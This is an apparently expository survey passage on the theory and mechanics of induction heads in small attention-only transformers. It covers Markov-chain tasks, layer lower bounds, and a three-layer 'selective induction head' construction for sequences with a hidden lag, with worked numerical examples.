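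Adhikari argues that GPT-2 small's circuit may be complicated because the model has to serve many tasks at once. That is plausible, but the tasks also differ. The small models trained on all 60 possible sequences in a single fixed format with six names, while GPT-2 small was given ordinary sentences from 15 templates. The one-layer model shows that the fixed-format task doesn't need a chain of heads across layers. Patching a trained model can show how that model uses its layers, but not whether the task requires them.

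## Counting pairs in context, and how many layers a task needs (2024)

Researchers can prove how many layers a task needs only if the task is simple enough to analyse exactly. In 2024 several groups used sequences from Markov chains, which, unlike ordinary text, have a known formula for the best possible prediction. They could find out which algorithm a model had learned by comparing its predictions with that formula and with the formulas for simpler strategies.

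### Markov chains

A Markov chain is a random sequence in which the next token depends only on the current one. Its transition matrix has one row for each current token and one column for each next token. With two tokens, A and B, it might be

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0.3 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix},$$

so that A follows A 90 per cent of the time and follows B 30 per cent of the time. Over a long sequence, the shares of A and B settle at fixed values, called the stationary distribution. Here they are 75 and 25 per cent, because at those values the steps from A to B ($0.75 \times 0.1$) are exactly as frequent as the steps from B to A ($0.25 \times 0.3$).

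In a chain of order $k$, the next token depends on the last $k$ tokens, so the transition matrix has a row for every possible run of $k$ tokens. With a vocabulary of five tokens, the matrix has 25 rows for order 2 and 125 for order 3.

### The statistical induction head

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained two-layer attention-only models on chains with two or three tokens. They drew a new transition matrix for every sequence, choosing each row at random from all possible probability distributions. A model can't store such a matrix in its weights, so it has to estimate the probabilities from the context. If token $i$ has had a successor $N_i$ times so far, and the successor was $j$ in $c_{ij}$ of those cases, the best estimate for a vocabulary of $S$ tokens is

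$$\Pr(\text{next} = j \mid \text{current} = i) = \frac{c_{ij}+1}{N_i+S}.$$

Suppose the context is A A B A A A B A. The current token, A, has been followed by A three times and by B twice, so the formula gives A a probability of 4/7 and B 3/7. Someone who counted only single tokens would put A at about 75 per cent, because six of the eight tokens are A.

Edelman and colleagues constructed weights that let two layers, with one head each, do the counting. The first head is an ordinary previous-token head. The second attends equally to every position whose recorded token matches the current one, and averages the tokens at those positions. In the example, it attends to five positions with a weight of 1/5 each. Three hold A and two hold B, so its output is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. An induction head with several equally good matches therefore computes frequencies, and Edelman and colleagues call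 it a statistical induction head. Its output is the plain ratio $c_{ij}/N_i$, without the added ones in the formula.

They tracked training with the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The models began with uniform guesses and soon came close to the single-token strategy. They stayed there for a long time, then moved abruptly to pair counts, close to the best possible loss. One-layer models never made the move to pair counts. By the end of training, the two layers' attention on a sample sequence matched the hand-written weights. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes the same division of labour, with only the first attention layer attending appreciably to the previous token.

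The match in both predictions and attention is good evidence, although it comes from observing the models, not from changing their internals. Edelman and colleagues also trained models on chains in which single-token frequencies carry no information. These models learned pair counting much faster, even when tested on the original kind of chain. Relying on single-token frequencies seems to delay pair counting and is not a necessary step towards it.

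### Learning which token depends on which

In a Markov chain, every token depends on the one before it. In *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024) studied a task that allows other patterns of dependence. Each position $i$ has at most one parent $p(i)$, an earlier position whose token determines the probabilities at $i$. For example, position 5 might depend on position 3, and position 4 on position 2. The pattern of parents is the same in every sequence, but the transition matrix changes from one sequence to the next. To predict well, a model must learn the pattern during training and estimate the matrix from the context.

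They studied a version of the attention-only model called the disentangled transformer, which Friedman and colleagues had introduced in 2023. Instead of adding each head's output to the residual stream, where outputs can overlap, this model appends it:

$$h^{(0)}_t = [\,e_{s_t},\, e_t\,], \qquad h^{(\ell)} = \bigl[\,h^{(\ell-1)},\; \mathrm{attn}(h^{(\ell-1)};\tilde A^{(\ell)}_1),\; \dots,\; \mathrm{attn}(h^{(\ell-1)};\tilde A^{(\ell)}_{m_\ell})\,\bigr].$$

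Here $e_{s_t}$ and $e_t$ are one-hot vectors for the token and the position, and $m_\ell$ is the number of heads in layer $\ell$. The operation $\mathrm{attn}(h;\tilde A)$ is $\mathrm{softmax}(\mathrm{mask}(h\tilde A h^\top))\,h$, in which one matrix $\tilde A$ replaces the separate query and key matrices. A final matrix $\tilde W_O$ turns the last vector into predictions and also replaces the value matrices.

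With one head per layer, the vector doubles in length at each layer. For 10 tokens and 20 positions, it starts with 30 entries and has 60 after the first layer and 120 after the second. After two layers it has four blocks: the original input, the first head's output, the second head's average of the original inputs, and the second head's average of the first head's outputs. These are the four paths that Elhage and colleagues obtained by expanding a two-layer model, but here each has its own entries in the vector.

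Nichani and colleagues proved that the change does not affect what an attention-only model can compute. Take an ordinary model with token embeddings $E$, position embeddings $P$ and value matrices $V_i$, and define

$$Z^{(0)} = [\,E,\ P\,], \qquad Z^{(\ell)} = \bigl[\,Z^{(\ell-1)},\ V^{(\ell)}_1 Z^{(\ell-1)},\ \dots,\ V^{(\ell)}_{m_\ell} Z^{(\ell-1)}\,\bigr].$$

At every layer, the ordinary residual vector equals $Z^{(\ell)}$ times the disentangled one. Setting $\tilde A = Z^\top Q K^\top Z$, with $Q$ and $K$ the ordinary query and key matrices, gives the same attention scores, so both models make the same predictions with the same number of layers and heads. Conversely, an ordinary model can reproduce any disentangled one if its residual stream is wide enough to hold all the blocks. The two kinds of model can therefore represent the same functions, but training may lead them to different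 solutions, and a trained ordinary model may not keep its heads' outputs separate.

In the trained two-layer models, nearly all the weights stayed small except those in three blocks. The first-layer block, which compares positions with each other, came to match the pattern of parents, so each position attended to its parent. The second-layer block compared the current token with the tokens the first layer had copied, which is K-composition. The third block sent the average of the attended tokens to the output. For 20 random patterns, the average attention from a position to its parent was 0.84. A more standard model with feed-forward layers also developed first-layer attention that roughly matched the pattern.

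The paper also explains why gradient descent finds the parents. At the start of training, the gradient raises the attention from $i$ to $j$ in proportion to a quantity $g_{ij}$. When $j$ is the parent, $g_{ij}$ equals the $\chi^2$ mutual information between the two tokens, a measure of how much one reveals about the other:

$$I_{\chi^2}(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} \frac{\Pr(x,y)^2}{\Pr(x)\Pr(y)} - 1 .$$

Any other earlier position is connected to $i$ only through the parent, and information can't increase along a chain of dependencies. The parent therefore has the largest $g_{ij}$, and attention to it grows fastest.

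We can calculate these values for two-token chains. Let $\lambda$ be the probability that A follows A plus the probability that B follows B, minus one, which is 0.6 for the matrix above. Looking back $d$ positions gives a $g_{ij}$ equal to the average of $\lambda^{d+1}$ over all the chains in training. If every possible row is equally likely, positive and negative values of $\lambda^{d+1}$ cancel whenever $d$ is even. The average is 1/6 for one position back, 0 for two and 1/15 for three. This fits a surprising observation by Edelman and colleagues, whose models favoured all odd distances for part of training, although only a distance of one is useful.

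The theorem of Nichani and colleagues shows that training can produce a solution, which is a stronger result than constructing the weights by hand, but it covers a simplified training process. Only the two attention blocks are trainable, the first layer trains to completion before the second, and the loss is an exact average over all possible sequences. Every transition probability must also be above some minimum, and the sequences must be long. Under these conditions, the loss approaches the best possible value as sequences grow, and the attention to each parent approaches one. The trained model also works on transition matrices unlike those in training.

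The theorem assumes that the second layer starts with a weak version of the right pattern, which training would otherwise have to produce. The gradient for the first layer is proportional to that pattern's strength. Edelman and colleagues found that, in a simplified model without softmax, the second layer has to acquire this pattern before the first layer receives a useful signal.

When positions have $k$ parents, Nichani and colleagues give weights for a two-layer model with $k$ heads in its first layer, each copying one parent. Trained models had the same arrangement, but there is no proof that training must produce it. This is hard to prove because the heads start out alike and training has to assign them different parents.

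### Partial matches and pseudo-counts

The counting account assumes that the second head attends only to exact matches, which requires extremely large weights. In *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026) worked out what the circuit computes at ordinary weights. They used chains of order $k$ and a circuit with $k$ first-layer heads, which copy the last $k$ tokens to each position. The second layer then compares the current context with every earlier one, token by token.

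Let $M$ be the set of places at which an earlier context agrees with the current one, $N_M$ the number of earlier contexts that agree at exactly those places, and $N_M(m)$ the number of these that token $m$ followed. For a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, the circuit's prediction is

$$\Pr(m) = \frac{e^{\kappa}/|V| + \sum_{M} e^{\beta_M} N_M(m)}{e^{\kappa} + \sum_{M} e^{\beta_M} N_M}, \qquad \beta_M = \sum_{r\in M}\beta_r .$$

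The number $\beta_r$ is the score for a match $r$ places back, and $\kappa$ is the score of the start token. In models without a start token, the terms with $\kappa$ disappear.

For example, a chain of order 2 might produce the sequence A B C C B A A C A B. The current context is A B, which has occurred once before, followed by C. Three other earlier contexts match it in one place and were followed by A, C and A. Four match it in neither place and were followed by C, B, A and B. If each matching place multiplies the weight by 5, the exact match has weight 25, each partial match 5 and each of the others 1, for a total of 44. C receives $25+5+1 = 31$ of this, A receives 11 and B receives 2.

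| Estimator | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matches only | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Partial matches included, factor 5 per place | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Exact matches and a start token worth one count per token | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

After a single observation, exact counting gives A and B zero probability. Older language models, which predicted words from counts of short word sequences, had the same problem with rare contexts, and their designers solved it by smoothing. One method mixes in the counts for shorter contexts, and another adds a small constant to every count. When its weights are moderate, the attention circuit does something close to the first, but its mixture shifts automatically towards partial matches when exact ones are rare, and it includes matches with gaps, such as contexts that agree two places back but not one. The start token produces the second kind of smoothing. It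 receives a fixed score whatever the context and contributes equally to all tokens, which supplies the added constant that the plain counting circuit lacks.

D'Angelo and colleagues tested this on chains of order 2 with five tokens. When the rows of the matrix were unrelated, trained models with a start token attended to exact matches and the start token, and performed close to the best possible predictor. Models without a start token spread their attention over partial matches. In a second set of chains, contexts that shared their most recent token had similar continuations. On these chains, models used partial matches even with a start token, and gave more weight to agreement on the most recent token. A hand-built circuit in which only $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ were trained did as well as fully trained models, including a standard transformer with a feed-forward layer.

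That strongly supports the account, because two numbers reproduce the performance of the full models, and the attention maps and the disentangled models' weights fit it too. Which values of $\beta$ are best remains an open question.

### Why one layer is not enough

Hand-written weights show that a model of a given size can represent an algorithm, but showing that no smaller model can do so takes a different kind of proof. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) gave a short proof of this kind for the basic induction task in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*.

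The proof begins with a game. Alice holds a list of $k$ bits, $f_1,\dots,f_k$, and Bob holds a number $i^*$ and wants to know the bit at that place. Only Alice can send a message, and she doesn't know Bob's number, so she must send at least $k$ bits. Now write the list as a sequence with a marker before every bit:

$$e_1\, f_1\; e_2\, f_2\; \dots\; e_k\, f_k\; ?$$

Bob uses "?" as the marker before the bit he wants and 0 as the marker before every other bit. A model that performs induction correctly must end this sequence with the token that followed the earlier "?", which is the bit Bob wants.

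In a one-layer model, the weight that a head gives each of Alice's tokens depends only on that token, its position and the final "?". Alice can therefore compute the total weight of her tokens and their weighted average, and send both to Bob, who adds the contribution of the markers and computes the answer. For $h$ heads of dimension $m$ with $p$ bits of precision, the length of her message is proportional to $hmp$. Since the message must contain at least $k$ bits, $hmp$ has to grow in proportion to the length of the sequence.

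The argument fails for two layers because the first layer can copy Bob's markers to Alice's positions, so Alice can no longer compute her share alone. A two-layer model needs only a constant number of heads and dimensions to do the task, and precision that grows logarithmically with the input length.

The bound holds for any embeddings, any positional information and any function applied after the attention layer. But it applies only to models that get every sequence right, and it matters only when sequences are long relative to the model's size. A single layer with 12 heads, 768 dimensions and 16-bit numbers has $hmp = 147{,}456$, so the theorem doesn't exclude induction over 1,024 tokens. Small one-layer models fail on much easier chains, but this is an experimental result about what they learn.

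Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues, in *Transformers on Markov data* (2024), proved a similar bound for counting. To estimate the frequencies for a chain of order 3 to within $1/(3T)$, where $T$ is the sequence length, a one-layer model must have heads and dimensions that together grow almost in proportion to $T$. Layer normalisation and feed-forward layers don't remove this limit.

### Chains of look-ups

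Some tasks chain several inductions together. In the sequence B C A B A, one look-up from the final A leads to the B that followed the earlier A, and a second look-up from that B leads to the C that followed the first B. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky showed in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) that $\lfloor \log_2 k\rfloor + 2$ layers with one head each are enough for a task with $k$ such look-ups, even though each look-up starts from the result of the one before.

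The construction needs fewer layers because it does the look-ups at all positions at once. After two layers, every position stores the place that one look-up from it leads to. In the next layer, each position fetches the result stored at that place, which is where two look-ups lead. Each further layer doubles the number of look-ups, to four and then eight. The construction allows any calculation at a single position, which amounts to unlimited feed-forward layers, so it isn't strictly attention-only.

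The matching lower bound, that the number of layers must grow with $\log k$, depends on an unproved conjecture about parallel computing. The conjecture is that a network of computers with limited memory needs a number of rounds proportional to $\log N$ to tell one ring of $N$ points from two rings of $N/2$ points. Sanford and colleagues proved that such a network can simulate a transformer, so a shallow transformer that could follow long chains of look-ups would refute the conjecture. The lower bound also assumes that $k$ grows as a power of the sequence length and that the model stays small compared with $k$.

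They also trained models with two to six layers on sequences of 100 tokens. Four layers handled up to four look-ups, five layers up to eight, and six layers up to sixteen, as the formula predicts. Some attention maps matched the intermediate look-ups in the construction.

*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) contains the first lower bound for several layers that needs no conjecture. For a related task that applies a series of functions one after another, it proves that $L$ layers fail at $L$ steps whenever

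$$H d p \le n^{2^{-4L}},$$

where $H$ is the number of heads, $d$ their dimension, $p$ the precision and $n$ the length of the input. The condition is so demanding that the bound has no practical force at this depth. For three layers the exponent is 1/4096, and even a model with $Hdp = 2$ would fall under the bound only for inputs of at least $2^{4096}$ tokens. The functions in this task also take two arguments, which makes it harder than a chain of simple look-ups. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) notes that a bound of this kind for simple chains still appeared to be an open problem.

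### Matching the last $k$ tokens

For a chain of order $k$, the final layer has to find every earlier place where the last $k$ tokens occurred in the same order. Each position therefore needs a record of the $k$ tokens before it, and there are several ways to build one.

| Layers | Heads in the first layer | Feed-forward layers and layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $k$ | not needed |
| $\lceil\log_2(k+1)\rceil + 1$ | 1 | not needed |
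| 3 | 1 | needed |
| 2 | 2 | needed |
| 2 | 1 | needed |

The first row is the arrangement of Nichani and colleagues, with one head per distance. The second, from Rajaraman and colleagues, doubles the number of tokens combined at each layer. The first layer combines each token with the one before it, the second combines that pair with the pair two places back, and so on, until the combined record is long enough for a final layer to compare. Rajaraman and colleagues give the total as $\lceil\log_2(k+1)\rceil$ layers, but this count omits the final comparison layer. For $k=1$ the formula gives one layer, although they use two for that case.

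With layer normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard length, Rajaraman and colleagues need only three layers of one head each for any $k$. One head encodes the whole context as a single weighted average, giving the most recent token a weight of 1, the one before it 3, then 9, and so on. The context A B A becomes 10 for A and 3 for B, while A A B becomes 12 and 1. No two contexts give the same numbers, but a dot product can score a different context higher than an exact match. A B A scores 109 with itself and 123 with A A B. After both vectors are scaled to length one, the scores are 1 and 0.98, so the exact match scores higher. The differences shrink rapidly as $k$ grows, so keeping the number of layers constant requires more bits per parameter.

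The first two layers of this design compute two such averages, one that includes the current token and one that stops just before it. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) computes both in the same layer with two heads, then with only one. In the one-head version, a feed-forward layer derives the first average from the second by removing the oldest token, which has the largest weight, and adding the current one.

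Rajaraman and colleagues also give a lower bound on the number of layers an attention-only model needs. They assume that attention in every layer but the last depends only on position, as it does in the circuits above. With one head per layer, two layers then can't match contexts of four or more tokens in this way, and three layers can't match contexts of six or more. A model could still avoid this limit by using attention that depends on the tokens, or by predicting well without matching whole contexts.

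What models learn is less settled. Edelman and colleagues found that attention-only models with one head per layer did no better than pair counting on chains of order 2, while models with three heads per layer came close to the best predictor. Rajaraman and colleagues trained standard transformers with one head per layer for longer. Their two-layer models learned chains of order 4, and their three-layer models learned chains of order 8. The longer training and the components that attention-only models lack may both have contributed to these results. The proof of learning in "What One Cannot, Two Can" covers only chains of order 1 and models with one head per layer, and it assumes that the feed-forward layer already works correctly.

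In all the Markov tasks, the distances to the relevant tokens are the same in every sequence, so training can store them in the weights. If the lag varies from sequence to sequence, each sequence is still a special case of a chain of order $k$, where $k$ is the largest possible lag. A two-layer model with $k$ heads could therefore, in principle, reach the right prediction by counting. But with a vocabulary of ten tokens and lags of up to three, it would need separate counts for 1,000 contexts, while a model that first worked out the lag would need them for only ten. None of these theorems proves that working out the lag requires a third layer. The evidence for that comes from experiments in which two-layer models fail.

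## A three-layer circuit that finds which past token matters (2025)

In *Selective Induction Heads*, D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion (2025) designed a task in which the lag changes from sequence to sequence, and wrote out the weights of a three-layer attention-only transformer that solves it. The transition matrix is the same for every sequence, so a model can learn it during training, but the model has to work out from the context which earlier token the matrix applies to. In the Markov tasks of 2024, the transition matrix changed with every sequence and the pattern of dependence was fixed.

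### Sequences with a hidden lag

The task has an alphabet of tokens, one transition matrix $P$ and a set $\mathcal K$ of possible lags. Each sequence has a lag $k$, which is drawn uniformly from $\mathcal K$ and not given to the model. The first $k_{\max}$ tokens, where $k_{\max}$ is the largest lag in $\mathcal K$, are drawn independently from the stationary distribution of $P$. Each later token $X_i$ is drawn from the row of $P$ that belongs to $X_{i-k}$.

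D'Angelo and colleagues call such a sequence an interleaved Markov chain. With lag 2, the tokens at odd positions form one chain and those at even positions form another, and neither affects the other. With lag 3, there are three separate chains.

A small example can serve for the whole circuit. There are two tokens, and A follows A with probability 0.9 while B follows B with probability 0.8:

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

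The possible lags are 1 and 2, and the model has seen A B A B A B. If the lag is 2, the sequence is two interleaved chains, A A A and B B B, which are both likely because each token tends to repeat. If the lag is 1, it is a single chain that has switched token five times in a row, which is very unlikely. The lag also changes the prediction for the seventh token. With lag 2, it depends on the fifth token, A, so A has probability 0.9. With lag 1, it depends on the sixth token, B, so A has probability 0.2.

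### The best possible prediction

A predictor that knows $P$ but not the lag should consider every lag and weight each one by how probable it is given the sequence. This is the Bayesian model average. Writing $P(a,b)$ for the probability that $b$ follows $a$, it is

$$\Pr(X_{T+1}=x \mid X_1,\dots,X_T) = \sum_{k\in\mathcal K} w_k\, P(X_{T+1-k},x), \qquad w_k = \frac{L_k}{\sum_{m\in\mathcal K} L_m}, \qquad L_k = \prod_{i=k_{\max}+1}^{T} P(X_{i-k},X_i).$$

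$L_k$ is the likelihood of the sequence under lag $k$. The first $k_{\max}$ tokens have the same probability under every lag, so they cancel.

In the example, $L_2 = 0.9\times0.8\times0.9\times0.8 = 0.5184$ and $L_1 = 0.2\times0.1\times0.2\times0.1 = 0.0004$. Lag 2 is 1,296 times as likely as lag 1 and receives a weight of 0.999. The prediction for A is just under 0.9.

As the sequence grows, the weight of the most likely lag approaches one and the others approach zero. The Bayesian model average then becomes the simpler maximum-likelihood rule, which picks the lag with the highest likelihood and predicts from the token at that lag. The two rules differ mainly on short sequences, where the evidence is mixed and averaging is safer than choosing a single lag.

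Attention computes weighted averages, so it is poorly suited to multiplying probabilities along the whole sequence. The circuit of D'Angelo and colleagues replaces the product with an average of scores that a softmax can produce.

### Layer 1: how well each lag explains each token

The construction uses the disentangled transformer, which appends each head's output instead of adding it. The input at position $i$ is again $[e_{s_i}, e_i]$, the one-hot vectors for the token and the position, so it has $2+6=8$ entries in the example.

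The single head in the first layer has the attention matrix

$$\tilde A^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} (\log P)^\top & 0 \\ 0 & M^{(1)} \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M^{(1)}_{ij} = \begin{cases} +\lambda & \text{if } i-j\in\mathcal K,\\ -\lambda & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\log P$ takes the logarithm of each entry and $\lambda$ is a large number. The upper block compares tokens, and the lower block compares positions. The score between position $i$ and an earlier position $j$ is therefore $\log P(s_j,s_i) \pm \lambda$, with the plus sign only if $j$ lies at one of the possible lags.

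The softmax exponentiates these scores. That undoes the logarithm and leaves the transition probabilities themselves, multiplied by $e^{\lambda}$ at the possible lags and by $e^{-\lambda}$ everywhere else. D'Angelo and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 500 in their experiments, so the positions outside the set receive essentially nothing. At the remaining positions, the factor $e^\lambda$ cancels when the softmax divides by the total, and the attention weight at lag $k$ is

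$$\tilde p_{i,k} = \frac{P(X_{i-k},X_i)}{\sum_{m\in\mathcal K} P(X_{i-m},X_i)} .$$

This is the normalized transition probability. It is the probability that $k$ is the lag, given only the token at position $i$ and its candidates. Token 6 in the example is B. The token one place back is A, which B follows with probability 0.1, and the token two places back is B, which B follows with probability 0.8. Dividing each probability by their sum, 0.9, gives 0.111 for lag 1 and 0.889 for lag 2.

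| Position | Token | Probability from one back | Probability from two back | Lag-1 score | Lag-2 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.182 | 0.818 |
| 4 | B | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.111 | 0.889 |
| 5 | A | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.182 | 0.818 |
| 6 | B | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.111 | 0.889 |

Later layers can read this head's attention weights because the inputs contain one-hot position vectors. Usually a head only uses its weights to mix information from other positions, and later layers can't read the weights themselves. But when this head averages the position vectors, the weight it gave to position $j$ becomes the $j$-th entry of the average. For example, the output at position 6 has 0.889 in the entry for position 4 and 0.111 in the entry for position 5, which are the weights the head gave those positions. The head also averages the token vectors, but the circuit doesn't use that average.

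### Layer 2: collecting the scores without mixing them

Each position now holds the scores for one token. To judge the whole sequence, the last position needs the scores of all the tokens from $k_{\max}+1$ onwards. The obvious solution is a head that attends equally to all of them, but it fails because of where the first layer puts the scores. The lag-$k$ score of token $i$ goes into entry $i-k$:

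| Scores of | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 | Entry 4 | Entry 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 3 | 0.818 (lag 2) | 0.182 (lag 1) | | | |
| Token 4 | | 0.889 (lag 2) | 0.111 (lag 1) | | |
| Token 5 | | | 0.818 (lag 2) | 0.182 (lag 1) | |
| Token 6 | | | | 0.889 (lag 2) | 0.111 (lag 1) |

Entry 4 contains the lag-2 score of token 6 and the lag-1 score of token 5. A head that averaged both positions would add 0.889 to 0.182, and no later layer could recover which lag had the larger score. The sum also loses almost all the information the circuit needs, because the two scores of a single token add up to one. Over a long sequence, a lag-1 score plus a lag-2 score therefore comes to one on average, whichever lag is correct.

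The construction avoids this by giving the second layer $K$ heads, where $K$ is the number of lags. Each head attends only to every $K$-th token, and the heads start at different places. Head $h$ ignores the tokens and uses only a mask on positions:

$$M^{(2,h)}_{ij} = \begin{cases} +\lambda & \text{if } i\ge j>k_{\max} \text{ and } (i-j) \bmod K = h-1,\\ -\lambda & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

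All permitted positions have the same score, so the head attends to them equally. It skips the first $k_{\max}$ positions because their tokens are drawn independently and contain no evidence about the lag.

At position 6 in the example, head 1 attends to positions 6 and 4, and head 2 attends to positions 5 and 3. In the part of each head's output that holds the scores, nothing overlaps:

- Head 1: $\tfrac12\,(0,\ 0.889,\ 0.111,\ 0.889,\ 0.111,\ 0)$
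- Head 2: $\tfrac12\,(0.818,\ 0.182,\ 0.818,\ 0.182,\ 0,\ 0)$

The last position now has every score in a separate entry. With lags 1, 2 and 3, the construction needs three heads. At position 10, one head attends to positions 10, 7 and 4, another to 9 and 6, and the third to 8 and 5.

The drawback is that the vector gets long. In the example, it grows from 8 entries to 16 after the first layer, 48 after the second and 96 after the third. With the settings D'Angelo and colleagues used in their experiments (sequences of 128 tokens, an alphabet of five and three lags), it ends with 2,128 entries.

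### Layer 3: choosing a lag and copying the token

The last layer has one head. At position $T$, it has to attend to the token that determines the next one. If the lag is $k$, that token is at position $T+1-k$, so a lag of 1 corresponds to position $T$ itself. The head's attention to each of these positions should depend only on the total score of the corresponding lag.

A position mask meets the first requirement. It has the same form as $M^{(1)}$ but is shifted one position later, with $+\lambda$ wherever $i-j+1$ is in $\mathcal K$, because this layer finds the parent of the *next* token.

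The scores are harder, because the head must add up the lag-2 entries when it compares position 6 with position 5, and the lag-1 entries when it compares position 6 with itself. One fixed matrix has to do both. The construction relies on a by-product of the second layer. Each head there averaged position vectors as well as scores, and so it also left a copy of its own attention row. Let $\hat p^{(h)}_i$ be the scores that head $h$ collected at position $i$, and $\hat m^{(h)}_j$ the copy of its attention row at position $j$. The third layer's score for lag $k$ is

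$$\lambda + \sum_{h=1}^{K} \bigl(\hat p^{(h)}_i\bigr)^{\!\top} C\; \hat m^{(h)}_{j}, \quad j = i+1-k, \qquad C_{ab} = \begin{cases} \beta & \text{if } (a-b) \bmod K = K-1,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

with an adjustable strength $\beta$.

The matrix $C$ relies on a fixed offset between positions. At position $i$, head $h$ attends to tokens $i-h+1$, $i-h+1-K$ and so on in steps of $K$. Their lag-$k$ scores lie in entries $i-h+1-k$, again in steps of $K$. At position $i+1-k$, the same head attends to positions $i-h+2-k$, also in steps of $K$. So for any $i$, $h$ and $k$, the entries with the lag-$k$ scores are one below the positions in this attention row, up to a multiple of $K$. $C$ picks out exactly these entries, and it excludes scores for other lags because consecutive lags leave different remainders when divided by $K$.

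In the example, $K=2$ and $C$ links odd entries with even positions and even entries with odd ones. Position 5 is the candidate for lag 2. Head 1 attended from there to positions 5 and 3, which are both odd, so $C$ selects the even entries of head 1's scores at position 6. These are the lag-2 scores of tokens 4 and 6, and they add up to 0.889 after the factor of one half. Position 6 is the candidate for lag 1. Head 1 attended from there to positions 6 and 4, so $C$ selects the odd entries, which add up to 0.111. Head 2 contributes 0.818 for lag 2 and 0.182 for lag 1 in the same way. The total is $1.707\beta$ for lag 2 and $0.293\beta$ for lag 1. These are twice the average scores of 0.854 and 0.146 because there are two heads. D'Angelo and colleagues absorb this factor of two into $\beta$, and $\beta$ includes it from here on.

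The softmax converts the two averages into attention weights. With $\beta=1$, position 5 receives 0.67 of the attention and position 6 receives 0.33. With $\beta=10$, position 5 receives 0.999, which equals, to three decimals, the Bayesian weight for lag 2.

The head then copies the token vectors from these positions. An output matrix, which is zero except for a block containing $P^\top$, multiplies the copied vector to look up the matching row of the transition matrix. The construction therefore contains the transition matrix twice, as logarithms in the first layer and as probabilities in the output matrix. With $\beta=10$, the copied vector is almost exactly the one-hot vector for A, and the output gives A a probability of 0.899 and B 0.101. With $\beta=1$, A gets only 0.67.

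### What Proposition 1 guarantees

D'Angelo and colleagues state the result for lags that form an unbroken run, such as 1 to 3 or 4 to 8. Their Proposition 1 is that for any such set of $K$ lags there is a three-layer disentangled transformer, with $K$ heads in its second layer, whose prediction at the last position is

$$\sum_{k\in\mathcal K} \tilde w_k\, P(X_{T+1-k},\,\cdot\,), \qquad \tilde w_k = \frac{\exp\Bigl(\frac{\beta}{T-k_{\max}}\sum_{i=k_{\max}+1}^{T}\tilde p_{i,k}\Bigr)}{\sum_{m\in\mathcal K}\exp\Bigl(\frac{\beta}{T-k_{\max}}\sum_{i=k_{\max}+1}^{T}\tilde p_{i,m}\Bigr)} .$$

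The proof is the set of weights just described, so it establishes only that three layers are enough for this predictor.

The formula is exact only in a limit. The masks need an infinite $\lambda$, although $\lambda = 500$ is close enough in practice. The second-layer heads must also attend to equal numbers of tokens, which requires $T-k_{\max}$ to be a multiple of $K$. With ten tokens and lags 1 to 3, seven tokens have useful scores, and the three heads average three, two and two of them. Each token in the group of three therefore has a weight of 1/3 in its head's average, and each of the other four has a weight of 1/2. The proof treats the groups as equal for large $T$, where the difference is negligible.

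### Selective induction heads

When $\beta$ is very large, the third layer attends only to the candidate with the highest average score. D'Angelo and colleagues call this kind of multi-layer circuit a selective induction head. Its earlier layers use the context to score each candidate rule, and its last layer copies the token that the best-scoring rule points to. An ordinary induction head always uses the same rule.

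Both circuits would predict A after A B A B A B, since A has followed B every time. Their predictions differ if the sixth token is A instead, giving A B A B A A. A has then been followed by B twice and by A once, so a head that counts pairs would give B a probability of 2/3. The average scores in the three-layer circuit are 0.677 for lag 2 and 0.323 for lag 1. The choice of lag hardly affects its prediction, because the fifth and sixth tokens are both A. It gives A a probability of 0.9 as the next token, as does the Bayesian model average. Pair counts are misleading here because with lag 2, neighbouring tokens belong to separate chains.

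The output matrix turns the copied token into a prediction, whereas in an ordinary induction head the copied token is the prediction. The difference isn't visible in the example because A usually follows A. If B usually followed A, the circuit would still copy A, and the output matrix would turn it into a prediction of B.

### How the scores differ from a likelihood

The average of normalized probabilities is not a likelihood, even though the two agree closely in the example. With two lags, each new token adds $\log\bigl(P(X_{i-2},X_i)/P(X_{i-1},X_i)\bigr)$ to the Bayesian log odds for lag 2 over lag 1. In the circuit, the quantity corresponding to these log odds is $\beta$ times the average of $\tilde p_{i,2}-\tilde p_{i,1}$.

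Bayes' rule therefore adds up the evidence across tokens, while the circuit only averages it. For A B A B A B, the log odds are 7.17 under Bayes' rule and $0.707\beta$ in the circuit, so $\beta=10$ happens to give almost the same answer. If the pattern continued from four useful tokens to eight, the Bayesian log odds would double to 14.3, but the circuit's would still be 7.07. With $\beta=1$ and two lags, neither lag could receive more than 0.73 of the attention, however long the sequence.

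A large $\beta$ fixes this for long sequences but makes the circuit overconfident on short ones. After A B A there is only one useful token, and the Bayesian weight for lag 2 is 0.818, but even with $\beta=10$ the circuit gives lag 2 a weight of 0.998. D'Angelo and colleagues tested the construction with $\beta=100$, where the predictor behaves like the maximum-likelihood rule and shares its disadvantage on short sequences.

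The circuit also limits how much any one token can affect the result. A token that is nine times as likely under lag 2 as under lag 1 adds 2.2 to the Bayesian log odds, while the circuit's scores for the two lags differ by 0.8 on that token. For a token that is a thousand times as likely, the figures are 6.9 and 0.998. If a transition is impossible under some lag, Bayes' rule eliminates that lag permanently, while the circuit only gives it a score of zero for that token. On a short sequence, the two methods can therefore favour different lags.

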